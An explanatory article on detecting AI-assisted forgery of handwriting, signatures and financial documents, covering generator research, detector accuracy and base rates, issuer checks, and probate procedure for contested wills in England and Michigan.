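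Scurich and colleagues warn that they did not design the study to estimate error rates in practice, and nine comparisons are very few. Examiners in real cases can also ask for more samples or decline to answer. According to NIST, a 2018 review of earlier studies found that experts and novices made roughly the same proportion of correct decisions, but novices made many more errors because experts more often declined to answer.

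### How a model imitates a writer

Most recent handwriting generators are diffusion models. In training, the developers gradually add random noise to pictures of handwritten words until nothing recognisable remains, and a neural network learns to predict the noise so that it can be removed. To produce a new word, the program starts from pure noise and cleans it up in steps, guided by the text to write and a numerical description of the writer's style.

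Handwriting generators differ in where they get their description of a writer's style. *WordStylist* (Nikolaidou, Retsinas and colleagues, 2023) gave each of 339 writers an identity number and trained a model on about 45,000 of their words, roughly 130 each. The model learned the handwriting style linked to each number, but it had no straightforward way to imitate anyone else. Later systems include a style encoder, a network that converts sample images into a list of numbers. Training pushes the lists for different writers apart and keeps those for the same writer close together. Such a system can use samples from a writer who was not in its training data. DiffusionPen uses five sample words, and One-DM needs only one.

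These programs produce pictures of words without using a pen, so any signs of pressure or stroke order are only patterns of light and dark. *HandwritingAgent* (2026) describes a different approach, in which a large language model plans the writing as lines instead of pixels. The paper acknowledges that its system could help people forge signatures, and reports that joined scripts such as Arabic are still harder for it to write naturally.

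### Why one test gives 71% and another 12%

Researchers usually measure how well a generator imitates a writer by training a program to recognise writers from genuine words, then counting how often it attributes generated words to the writer being imitated. Nikolaidou and colleagues (2023) got 70.67%. *InkShield* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports 11.94%, averaged over two such programs. Generators did not get that much worse in three years, so the gap must have another cause.

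The tasks were very different. The 2023 model imitated writers it had been trained on, with many words from each. In the 2026 test, the generator, One-DM, had only one word from each of 161 writers who were new to it, and the words it had to write were also new to it. Picking a writer at random would succeed once in 161 tries, or 0.6% of the time, so 11.94% is about 19 times better than chance. The imitated writer was among the program's top five candidates 36.52% of the time. The two programs identified the writers of genuine words far more often, 80% and 65% of the time, so One-DM evidently captured some of a person's handwriting style from a single word, but far from all of it.

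The type of image also matters, possibly more. *Generating Synthetic Data with Diffusion Models for Writer Identification* (Yazbeck, Peer and Fischer, 2026) tested words that DiffusionPen had generated in the styles of 310 writers from its training data. The recognition program attributed 9.17% of the generated words to the imitated writer in greyscale and 78.19% in pure black and white. For genuine words it scored 94.29% in greyscale and 82.87% in black and white, so the imitations did almost as well as genuine words there.

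Yazbeck and colleagues suggest that the greyscale program relied partly on traces of the ink and pen, which the generator did not reproduce, while the black-and-white program could use only the shapes of the strokes. They present this as an assumption, but it is consistent with the results. It may also explain part of the low InkShield result, since at least one of the two programs there used greyscale images. Nobody has yet separated the effect of image format from that of having only one sample.

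This should worry any office that accepts black-and-white scans, because that format discards the information that revealed which words were generated. The office could ask for colour or greyscale scans at no cost to the applicant, but this would help only a little, since a later generator could learn to imitate ink.

A high percentage in these tests shows that the generated shapes resemble the right person's handwriting. That resemblance is the first thing a forger needs, and producing it used to take practice. The percentages don't measure how likely a forgery is to fool an examiner, because the programs judged isolated words and had to choose from a list of writers, with no option for machine-generated writing.

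Xiong and colleagues ran their test to evaluate InkShield, a defence that makes faint changes along the edges of the strokes in an image before its owner puts it online, so that a generator picks up the wrong style. It cut the top-match rate from 11.94% to 2.03% while leaving the writing readable. It was weaker against two other generators, removing about 28% to 39% of the resemblance above chance. InkShield might suit a professor who posts handwritten notes, but it can't protect existing birthday cards and letters, which a forger in a family dispute is likely to have.

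### Can examiners recognise generated writing?

*Generative‐adversarial network for falsification of handwritten signatures* (Marcinowski‐Prażmowski, 2025) comes closest to directly testing whether the usual methods of signature examination work on AI forgeries. Marcinowski‐Prażmowski built a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older kind of image generator in which one network makes fakes while another tries to spot them, and used it to forge signatures from a limited number of examples. The usual methods worked on these forgeries, but the features that exposed them came mostly from poor image quality, which Marcinowski‐Prażmowski warns could improve.

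The examiners' methods passed largely because the images were poor. In the test by Nikolaidou and colleagues, diffusion models imitated style far better than two GANs, which scored below 5%, although the GANs worked from a few samples of each writer and had not been trained on those writers. Passing a test against GAN images is therefore weak evidence that the methods would detect forgeries made with current tools.

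In June 2025, three months after that study appeared, the American committees that develop forensic standards (OSAC) approved a request for research on the same subject. The request, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence-generated handwriting/signatures and the effect on handwriting examinations*, which NIST hosts, reports that nobody had studied whether examiners can distinguish AI-generated handwriting from natural human writing. OSAC ranked the need for this research as high. It also asked whether the existing American standard, which requires examiners to consider whether writing is original and shows signs of speed or distortion, also requires them to consider AI.

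The two documents can be reconciled because they address different questions. Marcinowski‐Prażmowski found telltale features in one generator's signatures. OSAC wants to know how often working examiners would notice such features in a mixture of real and generated writing, which requires a blind test like the one in 2022. The 2026 work described above used software to make the judgements, and no blind test of examiners on AI handwriting seems to have followed. Until somebody runs one, an examiner who testifies that they can always recognise generated writing has no published error rate to support them.

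The simplest defence is to require the original document. A generated signature printed onto a deed has no groove from a pen, and under a microscope it consists of toner or printer dots. To avoid these signs, a forger would have to get pen ink onto the page.

### Pens held by machines

Autopens have copied the signatures of politicians and executives since the 1940s, and newer robots can write whole letters with an ordinary pen. Both leave real ink and grooves in the paper, so an examiner who checks only for those will accept the writing as genuine.

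*Distinguishing Characteristics of Robotic Writing* (Dumitra, Guzowski and colleagues, 2018) compared robotic imitations of six people's handwriting with genuine samples. The researchers, most of them from the New York police laboratory, used documents from a company that sold robot-written letters. Four examiners could tell the robot's writing from the human writing. In the robot's writing, the pressure was too even, the order of the upstrokes and downstrokes varied, and some letters were so alike that one could be laid exactly over another.

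That is encouraging, but it comes from four examiners and one company's machines. A generative model could also remove the exact repetition by drawing a slightly different "e" each time. Uniform pressure would be harder to hide, because a picture of a word does not record how hard the writer pressed. A forger would need a machine that varied its pressure convincingly, and would have to find out how Hale varied hers.

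OSAC's *Detection of Machine Writing versus Human Writing* (2026) describes the research on signing machines as limited and calls for more, with medium priority. A separate request covers AI-generated writing, and neither addresses a forger who uses a machine to write out AI-generated handwriting in ink. Studies of robots have tested imitations that predate the current generators, and studies of generators have tested images, so it is unknown how well examiners would detect generated writing in real ink.

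### Who is left to do the work

A good method helps a registry only if it can find someone to apply it. NIST reports that 14% of publicly funded crime laboratories in the United States did their own examinations of questioned documents in 2014, down from 24% in 2002. Linton Mohammed, an examiner in northern California, said that no government laboratory there still did the work. Some of it has moved to private examiners, and large federal laboratories such as the FBI's have kept their units.

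Examiners are also getting old. A survey by the expert group that NIST convened found an average age of 57 among active members of the American Society of Questioned Document Examiners, though only 57 people answered. Some accounts still give a median age of 60, a figure the group has since corrected. People now write less by hand, which reduces both the demand for examiners and the supply of known handwriting samples. An examiner asked in 2050 to authenticate the signature of someone who is 30 today may have very little to compare it with.

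Training is slow, and the profession disagrees about how flexible it should be. Older American guidelines required the equivalent of 24 months' full-time supervised training, spread over up to four years. ANSI (2026), the body that oversees American standards, dealt with an appeal from someone who argued that a new training standard had dropped this flexibility without good reason. A stricter rule could keep out part-time trainees when few people are entering the field. The 2022 results, in which the less thoroughly trained examiners made more errors, are a reason to accept losing some of those trainees.

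ASQDE's *The Use of AI in Forensic Document Examination*, a statement from the same society of examiners, argues against using AI to decide who wrote a document until researchers have tested it alongside trained examiners and untrained people. The tests would have to cover tracings, imitations by experienced forgers, different levels of penmanship and different alphabets. The society's members have an obvious interest in the answer, but the demand is reasonable. The examiners' own largest study does not meet it, since it included no tracings and no forgers.

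## Checking a scan or digital file

If someone copies Margaret Hale's genuine signature onto the image of a deed, a handwriting examiner will correctly conclude that the signature is hers. Finding the forgery then requires checking the file. A clerk without forensic training can do this in five steps: ask for the native file, test the sums and identifying numbers, inspect the file's structure and metadata, run a detector (software that scores how likely a file is to be AI-generated or altered), and ask the issuer whether its records agree.

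The early steps take little effort and mostly catch careless forgers. The issuer's records are the only evidence on this list that a forger normally can't alter. When a house or a large payment depends on a document, the clerk should contact the issuer even if everything else looks fine.

### Judging by eye

The list leaves out looking closely at the page because people are bad at it. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in small disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts, and used six image generators to produce a counterpart of each. They deliberately recruited people without specialised forensic training, and 136 of them judged 20 images each, half of them real, knowing that some might be fake. Excluding the 5.4% of answers that were "unsure", participants were right 64.8% of the time,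 compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Their success depended heavily on the generator. They recognised 93% of the images from Qwen-Image-Plus, but only 51.0% of those from Flux-2-Max and 48.5% of those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, about the rate expected from guessing. Google and OpenAI have since released newer generators.

Participants called real receipts and lists "fake" in 51.3% of 119 judgements, which is more worrying for an office that handles documents. They called synthetic ones "fake" in 70.9% of judgements, so a "fake" verdict had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4 (70.9 / 51.3) and hardly changes the odds that a document is fake. A clerk who refused receipts on this basis would turn away about half of the honest applicants.

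Participants' accuracy rose with their confidence, from about 30% at the second-lowest of seven levels to 82% at the highest. Taking longer didn't help. The fastest fifth of answers were right 72.0% of the time and the slowest fifth 60.6%, probably because people spent longer on images they couldn't decide about. Participants couldn't zoom in during the test, so a clerk with a large screen might do somewhat better.

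People may not be able to spot an altered document even when they can compare it with the genuine one. In *When the Forger Is the Judge* (2026), Wu, Zhou and colleagues showed people real financial documents beside versions that OpenAI's generator GPT-Image-2 had partly altered. People identified the fakes 50.1% of the time, according to ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn*.

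### Ask for the native file

The native file is the one the issuer's software produced, which for a bank statement is usually the PDF the customer downloaded. A screenshot or photograph shows the same figures but loses the PDF's stored text, fonts and revision history, leaving much less to check later. If the original is on paper, the clerk should ask for the paper, or at least for a fresh colour scan made by someone trustworthy.

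Copying can also make detectors unreliable. In *TextFake*, Zhang, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested a detector called DFFreq. It passed 99.6% of genuine images and caught 32.5% of fakes. When they recompressed the images as JPEGs, as online platforms routinely do, it passed every image, genuine or fake. When they added random noise instead, it flagged 99.6% of the fakes but also 98.8% of the genuine images. An honest applicant could cause either failure by photographing a letter in poor light and sending it through a messaging app.

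A native file can still be a forgery. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026), AI agents replaced the account holder's name, address and identifying numbers in 47 real financial PDFs. The 134 edited PDFs carried the names of three fictitious loan applicants and kept the issuers' fonts and layouts.

Some applicants have innocent reasons for not supplying a native file. They may have closed the account or kept only a printout. If the file ought to exist and the applicant won't provide it, the clerk has good reason to contact the issuer, but the refusal doesn't prove forgery.

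### Test the sums and identifying numbers

On a bank statement, the opening balance plus payments in, minus payments out, should equal the closing balance. The account number should be the same on every page, and the salary on a payslip should appear as a deposit in the account. Anyone with a calculator can check these details without having to judge whether a font looks right.

Checking the arithmetic can help identify an AI-generated document. *GPT4o-Receipt* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI models on 935 AI-generated receipts and 300 genuine ones. Claude Sonnet 4 reported wrong sums on 97.2% of the generated receipts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 85.9%. The image generator drew numbers as shapes without calculating them, so a receipt might list items that add up to $24.74 but show a subtotal of $24.99.

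Thirty people rated how realistic the same receipts looked, typically spending 14 seconds on each image. On a five-point scale, they gave the generated receipts an average of 2.60 and the genuine ones 4.47, a wider gap than in any AI model's ratings. The researchers counted every score of 3 or less as "fake". By that measure, people caught 77.0% of the generated receipts and wrongly flagged 12.0% of the genuine ones, while Claude caught 97.2% and wrongly flagged 7.0%.

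Zhang and colleagues asked thirty people only about the appearance of receipts and inferred their verdicts afterwards. The result shows that people who only look at a receipt overlook bad arithmetic, so an office should make adding up a separate task, preferably for a spreadsheet. The study is too weak to support the researchers' conclusion that people can't see arithmetic errors, because nobody knows how many wrong totals the participants would have found if asked to add up the items.

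Checking the arithmetic will probably become less useful. The receipts came from an older OpenAI generator, and a forger can correct the sums before producing the image. But Zhang and colleagues estimate that Claude would keep about 94% of its combined score for catching fakes and avoiding false alarms even without the arithmetic errors, because it also noticed implausible addresses and goods that the shop wouldn't sell.

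Checking the arithmetic won't expose a forgery that leaves the amounts unchanged. In the loan study, the agents changed the stated owner of the money but left every transaction, date and balance intact. They also introduced mismatched identifying numbers, which Ren and colleagues knowingly left in the files. The researchers then hired three freelancers who had worked as loan processors or as underwriters, who assess applicants for lenders. Each reviewed one applicant's documents without knowing that anyone had altered them.

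The reviewers returned 132 judgements and marked 115 files as clear. Only 14 judgements cited a real sign of forgery, which was always a mismatched identifier. For example, the last digits of an account number differed between two parts of a statement, or one person had different taxpayer numbers on two tax forms. Several reviewers also noted cropped-looking transactions or inconsistent backgrounds, but the genuine statements had the same features. Reviewers suspected three more files because of a large transfer, an empty account and some amounts below one dollar, all of which were real.

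The reviewers missed most of the contradictions. Of the files reviewed, 23 contradicted themselves, and the reviewers noticed 9 of these. Another 78 contradicted a different file in the same application, and the reviewers noticed 5. A program that extracted and compared every account and taxpayer number could in principle have flagged all 101 files. It would have found nothing in the other 31, where the reviewers also found nothing.

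Such a program would also question honest people who have two accounts or have recently moved house. Ren and colleagues did not measure how often that would happen. Their test contained no genuine files as controls, so a reviewer who called every file suspicious would have appeared very good at spotting fakes. The figure of 14 in 132 is not an error rate for the profession, because it comes from only three reviewers, each working on a different application for a fee of $25 or $30. The task was advertised as taking one to three hours, which allowed about one and a half to four minutes per file. That may be realistic for a busy lender, but it doesn't test what an underwriter can do with more time.

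Scam AI, the company behind this research, advertises detection services and commercial licences for its datasets and models, so evidence that people can't spot forgeries helps its sales. An end note describes the researchers as its employees, although a footnote says that some are independent. *GPT4o-Receipt* also has a corresponding author who works there. The company's loan study still recommends confirming documents with the issuer, which a lender can do without buying a detector.

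### Inspect the file's structure and metadata

A PDF contains information that doesn't appear on the page. Its metadata usually includes the name of the software that created it and the date it was created, and sometimes the date it was last modified. The file also lists its fonts. Some programs save changes by adding them to the end of the file, which leaves a trace of each revision. In the loan study, some forged pay stubs still had the real account holder's name in their bookmarks, and two filenames contained traces of it. No reviewer mentioned this, though their PDF viewers may not have displayed the bookmarks.

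Most oddities of this kind have innocent explanations. A second revision might mean that somebody changed a date, or that the issuer's system added a digital signature after creating the page. *TrustPaper for forged PDF with Issuer Fingerprints* (El Jakani, Rhazi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that addresses this by comparing each file with the same issuer's usual files. The system is designed for French sick-leave certificates, which online medical platforms issue as PDFs. It learns the usual software, fonts, number of revisions and QR code from a set of genuine certificates (20 in the published example).

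Each departure from the usual pattern gets a score based on its seriousness. An unfamiliar font scores 65, and a modification date scores 80 if the issuer never writes one. The file's overall score is the higher of a weighted average across the checks and 90% of the score for the most serious departure. An overall score above 49 calls for human review, and one above 69 counts as falsification. An unfamiliar font alone therefore gives the file 58.5, enough for human review, while an unexpected modification date gives it 72, enough to count as falsification.

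The system flagged all 300 of the simpler forgeries and none of the 60 genuine files. When El Jakani and colleagues ran the same checks with general rules instead of an issuer's profile, every file scored 49.5, so the checks could not distinguish forged files from genuine ones. A clerk without special software can apply this result by comparing the file properties of a disputed statement with those of several genuine statements from the same bank and period. This is far more informative than searching the metadata for anything unusual.

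The system missed all 60 forgeries that matched the issuer's profile, as its designers expected. Its 300 successes amount to only ten distinct tests, five techniques for each of two issuers, because its fixed rules gave the same score to every file forged in the same way for the same issuer. Both issuers were synthetic because real certificates contain health data, and nobody yet knows the error rates on real ones. If an issuer upgraded its software, the system would also raise false alarms until someone updated the profile.

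A scan's metadata describes the scanner or phone, not the person who wrote the original document. The name of an editing program in the file doesn't prove forgery, since an honest applicant who combines scanned pages into one PDF will also leave it there. A clean result proves even less, since El Jakani and colleagues use "authentic" only to mean that a file is consistent with the issuer's usual output.

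### Run a detector

Detectors analyse the image itself. Some look for edited areas, and others look for statistical traces of an image generator. General-purpose chatbots can also give a verdict on an uploaded image. Specialised detectors usually produce a score, and the office must choose the threshold above which it treats a file as suspicious.

Researchers often report a detector's AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that it scores a randomly chosen forgery higher than a randomly chosen genuine file. Suppose two forgeries score 0.9 and 0.4, and two genuine files score 0.5 and 0.1. There are four ways to pair a forgery with a genuine file, and the forgery scores higher in three, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1. AUC is convenient for comparing detectors because it doesn't depend on the threshold, the score at which a file is flagged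 as a forgery. The number of honest applicants whose files are wrongly flagged does depend on the threshold, so an office can't work it out from the AUC.

*AIForge-Doc* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether detectors could spot small AI edits on 4,061 receipts and forms. Each forgery changed one numeric field, and the typical edit covered 0.9% of the image. The detector TruFor had an AUC of 0.751, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.96 on an older set of manipulated images. DocTamper, a detector trained on document forgeries, scored 0.563, compared with 0.98 on its own test. The chatbot GPT-4o scored 0.509. The paper's corresponding author also works at Scam.ai.

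TruFor ranked the forgery as more suspect about three times in four, so Wu and colleagues go too far in describing the forged values as indistinguishable to automated detectors. Their description is fair for GPT-4o and nearly fair for DocTamper. TruFor did much worse on the newer GPT-Image-2 forgeries, for which ChannelNews reports scores of 0.599 for TruFor and 0.585 for DocTamper. GPT-Image-2 classified nearly 85% of its own forgeries as genuine. These tests covered only the image. Changing one price or total will often make the figures on a receipt inconsistent, so checking the arithmetic could expose some forgeries that the detectors missed.

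The TextFake test by Zhang and colleagues contains 20,000 images full of text, half of them genuine, in 28 languages. Of the 17 methods tested for classifying whole images as genuine or fake, the best, GAPL, was 79.3% accurate. It caught 76.2% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 17.5% of the genuine images. About four-fifths of the images are screenshots, many from news sites and forums, so the results are only a rough guide to how well these methods would work on certificates and bank letters.

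Chatbots were much less likely to call an image fake. In TextFake, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged only 2.6% of genuine images but caught just 37.8% of fakes. Tan and colleagues found the same tendency in four other models, which called none of the 200 real photographs synthetic but caught an average of only 5.9% of the images from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. Even with no false alarms on 200 photographs, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, which would mean 1,500 false accusations per 100,000 genuine files. Claude did much better on generated receipts, probably because they contained wrong sums and other errors in their content that a more careful forger would avoid.

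Asking a second chatbot adds little, because the four models in Tan's study tended to make the same mistakes. The models were also less accurate when their stated confidence was higher. People's errors had little in common with the models', which gives some support to using both a person and a chatbot.

*Beyond Natural Images* (Fu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI-image detectors do worse on documents than on ordinary photographs. Some of the researchers work at Baidu, a Chinese technology company. They took 545 photographs of documents and 545 other photographs, regenerated both sets with the same AI models, and set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of genuine images. DDA, one of the strongest detectors, caught 72.7% of the fake ordinary photographs but only 59.4% of the fake documents. Its detection rate for documents ranged from 23% to 95% across generators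 and settings.

Fake documents are hard to detect partly because a document is mostly blank. Many detectors examine a square from the centre of the image, which may contain little besides paper, while the traces of generation are concentrated around the letters. When Fu and colleagues switched their own detector to the area with the most text, its average accuracy on a larger test, AIGDoc, rose from 69.5% to 79.1%. Training it on documents raised that to 85.3%. The best existing detector, PROBE, scored 70.2%.

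This seems to contradict TextFake, where most detectors did worse on images with more text. Fu and colleagues convincingly attribute the difference to the detection threshold. With a fixed threshold, their detectors also caught fewer fakes in dense text. But the threshold needed to hold false alarms at 5% was much lower there, falling for the detector B-Free from 0.779 in blank areas to 0.214 in the densest text. After this adjustment, most detectors separated real from fake better where there was more text. A supplier's default threshold may therefore be badly wrong for an office's documents, and the office should set its own using files it knows to be genuine.

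The averages also hide enormous differences between generators. These are some of the AIGDoc accuracy figures, on sets with equal numbers of genuine and fake images:

| Type of fake | Generator | PROBE | Fu and colleagues' document-trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document | Seedream 4.5 | 99.5% | 95.7% |
| Whole document | GPT-Image-2 | 51.2% | 83.9% |
| Edited photograph of a document | FLUX.1-Kontext | 50.7% | 93.5% |
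| Edited photograph of a document | Nano-Banana-2 | 50.4% | 60.6% |
| Edited born-digital document | Qwen-Image-Edit | 39.1% | 65.6% |
| Edited born-digital document | Nano-Banana-2 | 36.1% | 50.0% |

A supplier could truthfully advertise PROBE as 99.5% accurate on AI-generated documents by citing only the first row, but an office can't control which generator a forger uses.

Detectors that score below 50% on born-digital documents are a serious problem for honest applicants, because they can flag genuine documents as fake. DDA scored 23.9% on the Qwen-Image-Edit set, so it must have flagged more than half of the genuine documents, even if it also missed every fake. Existing detectors were trained mainly on camera photographs, and they seem to classify clean digital pages as artificial. An office that receives bank statements as PDFs should test such a detector on genuine statements before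 converting applicants' PDFs to images and running it on them.

### Newer detectors with high scores

Some recent results look much better. *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026), by the GuangJian Team at Ant Group, the Chinese company behind Alipay, reports a score of 95.77% on images from GPT-Image-2. The team trained its detector on 12.5 million samples, many from private business data. The documents among them covered more than 4,000 classes, including contracts, invoices and certificates.

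The 95.77% score comes from a test of 71 images, of which the detector got 68 right. Fourteen of the images were documents. Even if it caught all 14, that would be weak evidence, because a detector that catches only 80% of such forgeries would do the same about 4% of the time. The description of the test mentions only generated images. If the test included no genuine ones, a detector that called everything fake would have scored 100%. The average of 87.4% across several established document tests is more useful, although many of those tests contain older kinds of forgery.

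*Detect Any AI-Counterfeited Text Image* (Qu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test, using 793,731 AI-made or AI-altered images and 144,657 genuine ones in 108 categories. Some of these researchers also work at Ant Group. They kept certain generators, languages and types of image out of the training data to test their detector, DS-Net, on unfamiliar material, and report that it significantly outperforms earlier methods. This design is much more relevant to an office, since next year's forgeries will come from generators that today's detectors were not trained on.

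Even if a detector's developers report high accuracy, an office still needs to test the software on its own documents. Running it on 300 files that the issuer has already confirmed would cost little. If it flagged 15 of them, the office could expect false alarms for roughly 5% of honest applicants, a rate that advertised accuracy figures usually omit.

### What a flag is worth

On photographed documents, DDA caught 59% of fakes at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of genuine documents. Suppose an office runs it on 100,000 files in a year and gets the same rates. If 100 of the files are forged, DDA would flag 59 forgeries (59% of 100) and 4,995 genuine files (5% of 99,900). If 5,000 are forged, it would flag 2,950 forgeries and 4,750 genuine files.

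| Result for 100,000 files | 100 forged | 5,000 forged |
|---|---|---|
| Forgeries flagged | 59 | 2,950 |
| Forgeries missed | 41 | 2,050 |
| Genuine files flagged | 4,995 | 4,750 |
| Share of flagged files that are forged | 1.2% | 38% |
| Share of unflagged files that are forged | 0.04% | 2.2% |

Both columns use the same detector, so a flag has the same likelihood ratio in each, about 12 (59 / 5). Only the base rate differs. If the first office refused every flagged document, it would wrong about 85 honest people for each forger it stopped. If the second office did the same, it would still wrong more than one honest person for each forger it stopped.

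A flag is much better as a reason to contact the issuer. If 100 of 100,000 files were forged, an office that picked files at random would have to make about 1,000 enquiries to find one forgery. If it contacted issuers only about flagged files, it would need about 86. If 5,000 were forged, it would need 20 enquiries when picking at random and fewer than 3 when using flags.

The absence of a flag is weak evidence that a file is genuine. The check fails to flag 41% of forgeries and 95% of genuine files, so a clear result has a likelihood ratio of 0.43, which means it reduces the odds of forgery to 43% of what they were. The 0.04% in the first column is low mainly because forgeries were rare to begin with.

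The tool with the higher overall accuracy can also be the wrong choice for an office. In TextFake, GAPL was more accurate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (79.3% to 74.3%). But Claude wrongly flagged only 1.2% of genuine images while catching 50.9% of fakes, so a flag from it had a likelihood ratio of about 42, compared with about 4 for GAPL. In the office with 100 forgeries, Claude would flag about 51 of them and 1,200 genuine files. GAPL would catch 76 but also flag about 17,500 genuine files. An office with few staff and few forgeries would do better with Claude, if these rates held for its own documents.

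### Confirm with the issuer

To verify a bank statement, the clerk should find the bank's contact details independently of the statement, because a forger can print an accomplice's telephone number on it. As with the serial-number look-up in Busan, confirming that a statement exists doesn't confirm its balance, so it is safer to ask the bank to confirm the name, dates and amounts, or to send its own copy directly.

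Banks and clinics often refuse to discuss a customer without that person's consent, so an office should request consent on the application form, before any suspicion arises. Ren and colleagues also suggest obtaining account information through a trusted channel, so that the office does not have to rely on a file from the applicant. If an issuer offers no way to check a document, a comparison like the one El Jakani and colleagues propose may be the best substitute, since it requires genuine examples from the issuer but no reply about the disputed file.

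Confirming a document with its issuer can fail even when the office does everything correctly. Someone who invents an employer can also pose as that employer and confirm the payslips. A dishonest employee may have altered the issuer's records, or the company may have closed, leaving nobody to ask. For payslips, the clerk can reduce the risk by checking that the employer is listed in a public register and that the wages reached a bank account, because a forger would then have to deceive several unconnected sources.

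For a private document such as Hale's deed, the clerk can rely on the land registry's copy. A homemade will may have no such copy, so when a family sends only a scan, the clerk's most useful step is to ask for the paper original.

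## Proving a will

A probate registry normally requires the original paper will, which avoids the worst problems with scans. But by the time the registry receives it, the testator (the person who made the will) has died. *The future of will disputes part three* (2025), a guide from the law firm Kingsley Napley, describes the deceased as the primary witness in a fraud claim, but one who cannot testify. To make up for this, the law requires other people to watch the signing.

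### From signing to grant in England and Wales

*Mosammat Shapna Khatun v Shamim Hasan & Anor* (Shea, 2025), a High Court judgment on an allegedly forged will, quotes the requirements of the Wills Act 1837. The will must be in writing, and the testator must sign it or direct someone else to sign it in their presence. Two witnesses must be present together when the testator signs or confirms an earlier signature, and each must then sign in the testator's presence. A handwritten will also needs two witnesses, with an exception for soldiers on active service and sailors at sea.

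A will does not require a lawyer or registration. A beneficiary who witnesses the will loses their gift under it, so a forger who wants the estate has to find two other people to sign as witnesses, or invent them.

After the death, the executor (the person named in the will to deal with the estate) sends the original will to the probate registry and signs a statement that the application is true. Staff check that the will appears properly signed and witnessed, but they don't normally telephone the witnesses or compare the signature with known samples. If the will lacks an attestation clause (the paragraph recording that the witnesses saw the signing), or something else looks wrong, they ask for evidence from a witness. Otherwise they issue a grant of probate, which allows the executor to collect money from banks and sell the house.

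Anyone who suspects a forgery can lodge a caveat, a renewable six-month notice that stops the registry from issuing a grant. Stewarts, a law firm that handles such disputes, recommends lodging one early, because a fraudster will want to collect the estate quickly. Once a grant has been issued, the objector has to ask a court to revoke it. A court that upholds a will after hearing the evidence grants probate "in solemn form", which is much harder to reopen than an ordinary grant.

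Few wills are contested at trial. GB News' *Inheritance row erupts in court after son wins battle against sister* cites an estimate by solicitors that people dispute as many as 10,000 wills a year in the UK and settle most of the disputes before trial. The estimate is rough, and many of those disputes have nothing to do with forgery. Registries in England and Wales alone issue more than 200,000 grants a year, so at least 95% of estates probably pass without any dispute, in which case the only check on the signature is that it is present.

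The system relies on a disappointed relative to object, so it best protects people with attentive families. Stewarts describes frauds against estates with no known will or heirs. In these cases, a legitimate heir-finding company traces distant relatives, who then learn of a will naming a stranger as sole executor and beneficiary. These relatives may never have met the deceased and are unlikely to recognise a false signature.

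### The procedure in Michigan

Michigan's probate code largely follows the Uniform Probate Code, a national model that many other states have also used. A Michigan will normally needs two witnesses, who need not be present together. If the testator and witnesses also swear to the signing before an officer such as a notary, the will becomes "self-proved", and a court can usually accept it without calling the witnesses. A court official called a register can admit an original will informally, without a hearing. If someone objects, a judge hears the case. The person relying on the will must produce basic evidence that the testator signed it properly, and an objector who alleges fraud must prove it.

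Michigan has looser rules than England for handwritten wills. A will with no witnesses is valid there if the testator dated and signed it and wrote its important parts by hand. This helps someone who falls ill suddenly and has only a pen and paper, but it also lets a forger work without accomplices. The forger still has to produce a page or more of convincing handwriting in ink, which gives an examiner far more to compare than a signature. A machine that writes with a real pen could make that handwriting easier to forge.

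### How the will in Khatun v Hasan failed

Monir Shaikh, a solicitor in London, died of Covid-19 in April 2020. His only child, Mosammat Khatun, believed he had left no will and obtained authority to administer his estate. In May a man named Shamim Hasan told her solicitors there was a will. It was dated 19 September 2019, left everything to Hasan and expressly excluded Khatun. Rajesh Pathania, a friend of Shaikh's, was both executor and witness, and another friend, Mr Alam, was the second witness.

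Khatun's solicitors repeatedly asked for a copy. The registry issued a grant on the disputed will in December 2020. A caveat could have held up the grant. Khatun began her claim the following March, and the court ruled against the will in July 2025, more than four and a half years after the registry accepted it.

Both witnesses testified that they had seen Shaikh sign, but their evidence failed because nothing else supported it. They described three meetings at his office to draft and sign the will, but nobody produced a text message, email or telephone record arranging any of them. Shaikh had supposedly typed the will on his own computer, yet the defendants offered no file, backup or metadata, and did not explain why they had none. He used another firm for all his legal work, but had apparently drafted this will himself and given the original to Pathania, who kept it in a shoebox on a wardrobe.

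The will also disposed of property in Pakistan. There was no evidence that Shaikh had ever owned any there, and Shea could think of no reason he would have made that mistake. She concluded that he most likely neither wrote the will nor knew of it.

The dates contained another contradiction. Pathania said that when he first told Hasan about the will, Hasan already knew that Khatun had obtained authority over the estate. Hasan had learned this from a letter dated 18 May, which could not have arrived by post before the 19th. But both men said this meeting took place on the 18th. Shea noticed the contradiction only while writing her judgment, so neither man had a chance to explain it. She added that she would have found the will suspicious anyway.

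Stewarts lists clumsy drafting and the misspelling of Khatun's first name among the factors in the case. Such flaws are weak evidence that another will is forged, because Shea found them equally consistent with a genuine one. Nobody had shown that Shaikh was good at drafting wills, or that he always spelled the name the same way. Chatbots have made this kind of evidence even weaker, since a forger can now get fluent legal wording for free. But a chatbot could not reliably supply the countries where Shaikh owned property unless the forger already knew them.

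Handwriting evidence played a minor part. An examiner found ten differences between the disputed signature and known ones, but she had only copies to work from, and Shea had reached her conclusion before turning to the examiner's report.

### Who has to prove what

Shea had to reconcile two rules. Courts presume that a will which looks properly signed and witnessed is valid, and require very strong evidence to find otherwise. But earlier judges had held that when someone alleges forgery, the person relying on the will must prove that it is genuine. Shea reconciled the rules by first asking whether the evidence as a whole was suspicious. Because it was, Hasan and Pathania had to show that the will was more likely genuine than not, and they failed.

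Trusts and Estates' *Are these the "forgeries of jealousy"?* calls this reasoning questionable and suggests that courts may need to reconsider it. One difficulty is that the suspicion rule she quoted comes from a case about whether a testator knew and approved the will's contents, not whether the testator signed it. In *Sangha v Sangha* (2021), another judge reasoned more simply that the person relying on the will always has the burden of proof, but forgery is so unlikely that they will usually meet it unless there is cogent evidence of forgery.

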